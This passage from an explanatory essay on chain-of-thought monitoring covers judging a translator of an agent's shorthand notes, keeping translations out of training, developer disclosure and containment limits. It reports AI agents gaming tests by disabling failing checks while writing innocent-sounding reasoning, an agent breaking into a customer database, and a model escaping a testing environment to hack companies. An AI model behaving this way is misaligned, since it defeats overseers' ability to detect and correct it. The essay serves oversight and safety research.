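| Approving a deployment | No | Tests of the whole monitoring system, and limits on what the model can do if monitoring fails |

The absence of an admission should never stop an investigation that the staff have other reasons to open.

When a translation doesn't mention an incident, that is weaker evidence of the agent's innocence than it seems, because a translator is more likely to sanitize when there is something to hide. Suppose customer records have leaked, and the staff think there is a 30% chance that the agent was responsible and recorded this in one of its notes. The translation doesn't mention it. If the translator had a 10% chance of sanitizing whatever the agent had done, the chance that the agent was responsible would fall to 5.5%. But if the chance of sanitizing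 were 24% when the agent was responsible and 4% when it wasn't, which still averages 10%, the chance that the agent was responsible would fall only to 9.9%. If the translator had also passed the checks, that chance would fall to about 4.5%.

Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on how long a further investigation would take and how much harm wrongly closing the case would do. If the investigation would take five days and reliably settle the matter, and wrongly closing the case would be as bad as losing 250 days, the staff should keep investigating while the chance is above 5/250, or 2%. The database's own access records might bring it below that. If the staff have to stop earlier, they should report that they found no admission, not that the agent did nothing wrong, and name the translator and the checks it passed.

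To approve a deployment, the staff would have to make a claim about notes the agent hasn't written yet. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz outlines a two-part safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without its chain of thought. They would then show that monitoring would detect any dangerous capabilities the chain of thought adds, which is the only part a good translator helps with.

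The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends making monitorability a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had reduced monitorability but released it anyway. Davies and Bearman note that the disclosure attracted significant scrutiny, but they conclude from the release that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

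### Why translations should stay out of training

If the translation shows that the agent broke into a database, the staff may be tempted to lower the agent's reward in training whenever a translated note describes forbidden conduct. The agent could then earn a higher reward either by behaving better or by writing notes that sound innocent in translation.

An experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows the danger. The researchers gave a reasoning model partly written programs and told it to make all of each program's tests pass. Another model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could see the first model's reasoning and not just its actions, because that model often stated its plans openly, in remarks such as "Let's hack."

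The researchers then lowered the agent's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating. In one example, an agent trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, then did so. An agent trained with the penalty wrote "Nothing problematic here", considered several possible bugs, and then replaced the check it was failing with a line that does nothing.

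In this part of the experiment, the monitor saw only the reasoning. A monitor that also saw the edit might well have caught the cheating. The result shows that training can remove the signs of cheating from a model's reasoning, but not that it hides the cheating from every kind of monitor. Skaf and colleagues' experiment with penalized strings, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that models under pressure to change their reasoning may learn to obscure it in actively misleading ways.

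No experiment described here trained a model on translations of its notes, but such training would create the same incentive. The problem would be worse if the translator were a copy of the agent and received the same training, because the penalties could teach both to leave things out.

Penalizing only actions that the log confirms doesn't entirely solve the problem. If the staff find those actions by reading the notes, the agent still gets a lower reward for candid notes than for evasive ones. It is safer to use the translation to find a weakness and then fix it. Similarly, when OpenAI's agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its training tasks, the team fixed the bugs that allowed them. The staff could change the admin password and restrict the agent's access to the database without changing how the agent is rewarded for its notes.

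OpenAI recommends against applying strong pressure to the reasoning of frontier models. It suggests that companies wanting to show users reasoning that complies with their policies leave the original alone and have a separate model summarize or sanitize it. Monitors can then work from the original. An outside overseer who receives only the sanitized version should treat it as a text with material deliberately removed.

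### Refusing unreadable notes

If the translator fails the checks and the staff have no better one, they can refuse work that comes with unreadable notes. This is practical when somebody can redo the work or verify the finished product without the notes. For example, a company can test a small software change thoroughly without knowing what the agent was thinking, but this would be much harder with a change of 10,000 lines.

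The staff can also require readable notes from now on. They could tell the agent to write in ordinary English, give it a list of permitted abbreviations, and stop the work when a reviewer can no longer follow it. The 0-to-4 legibility scale could provide a cutoff. Telling the agent to write clearly is safer than training it to, because training also puts pressure on what it writes. Even so, a model that can adjust its reasoning to an overseer's preferences may be able to write reasoning for show. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the lack of this ability as reassuring. OpenAI has since reported substantially more of it in Astra, while Google DeepMind found no more in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman consider the ability a likely prerequisite for deliberately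 misleading reasoning, but stress that a model with it may not use it that way.

Neither measure addresses the 2,000 existing passages. The staff should keep them and mark them unread, since a better translator may become available.

### What developers disclose

An outside evaluator may succeed where the staff have failed, but only with access to the original text, and the developer usually controls that access.

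Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about the monitorability of their models, using system cards and research published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information.

| Information | What it would tell an overseer | Disclosure by all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning, and details of the model's architecture | Whether the model still needs to write its reasoning down | Partial |
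| Naturalness | Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning matches how the model reached its answer | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behavior gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

"Partial" typically means that a developer covers only one subject or method, publishes the information in a research paper instead of a system card, or provides summaries instead of raw data. Even the full disclosures on uplift are hard to compare, because the developers use different tasks and measures. Most of the results come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates by scoring each for qualities such as how much it reveals and how easily an outsider could verify it. They acknowledge that the scores depend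 partly on their judgment.

Of the five, access to raw reasoning matters most to the staff, but developers have reason to be cautious about it because the text is useful to competitors and sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. Developers that took part in a METR pilot assessment have already shared raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may share them for some specific purposes.

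Even the raw text may not be enough. According to media reports, Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. An evaluator who read every word such a model wrote could still miss much of its reasoning, so Davies and Bearman also ask for details of the architecture. They describe a related proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and have outsiders verify the figure.

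### Limits that work without reading

The staff could also reduce how much depends on the notes. If the agent had never had access to the customer database, the staff would have less need to know what `in:adm` meant.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) draws recommendations of this kind from that year's security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A system outside the agent's control should decide which network addresses the agent can reach and block all others by default. The agent shouldn't be able to touch its own logs or the mechanism that shuts it down. Unless a task requires real passwords, the agent should get fake ones, including some that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Monitors should watch for actions such as searching for credentials, gaining extra permissions, or passing information between agents meant to work separately. A fake admin password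 that only sounds an alarm would have alerted staff to the attempted break-in at once, regardless of the notation used.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) offers a more general argument for such limits. Categories like deception and planning are people's hypotheses about how a model works, and they may not cover everything that happens inside it. Overseers therefore need safeguards that remain useful when they only partly understand a model, and they may sometimes have to contain a model before they understand it. This argument is strongest for alien reasoning and weaker for a shorthand that an engineer could learn.

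Limits on what an agent can do also have weaknesses. An agent repairing a customer database needs access to it, and a harmful change can look much like a useful one. In Shiromani and Richter's sample of cheating agents, a monitor that saw only the actions missed 23% of the cheating. Containment can also fail. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) mention a case in which Google's Gemini broke out of another organization's testing environment and hacked several companies. They argue that AI capabilities shouldn't advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize the systems.

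Korbak and colleagues consider chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but worth keeping alongside other safeguards. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this view. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. But OpenAI was judging its own system after the fact, and the agents wrote mostly in recognizable English.

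The staff should decide how much effort to put into reading the agent's notes based on what the reading adds. They can measure this the way developers measure uplift, by giving one group of reviewers the log and another the log and the translation, then comparing how many known incidents each group finds. If the translation adds little, they should spend their time on access controls and better logs. If it helps reviewers find incidents they would miss with the log alone, the staff have reason to keep both the access controls and the translator, and to keep testing the translator as the agent and its shorthand change.
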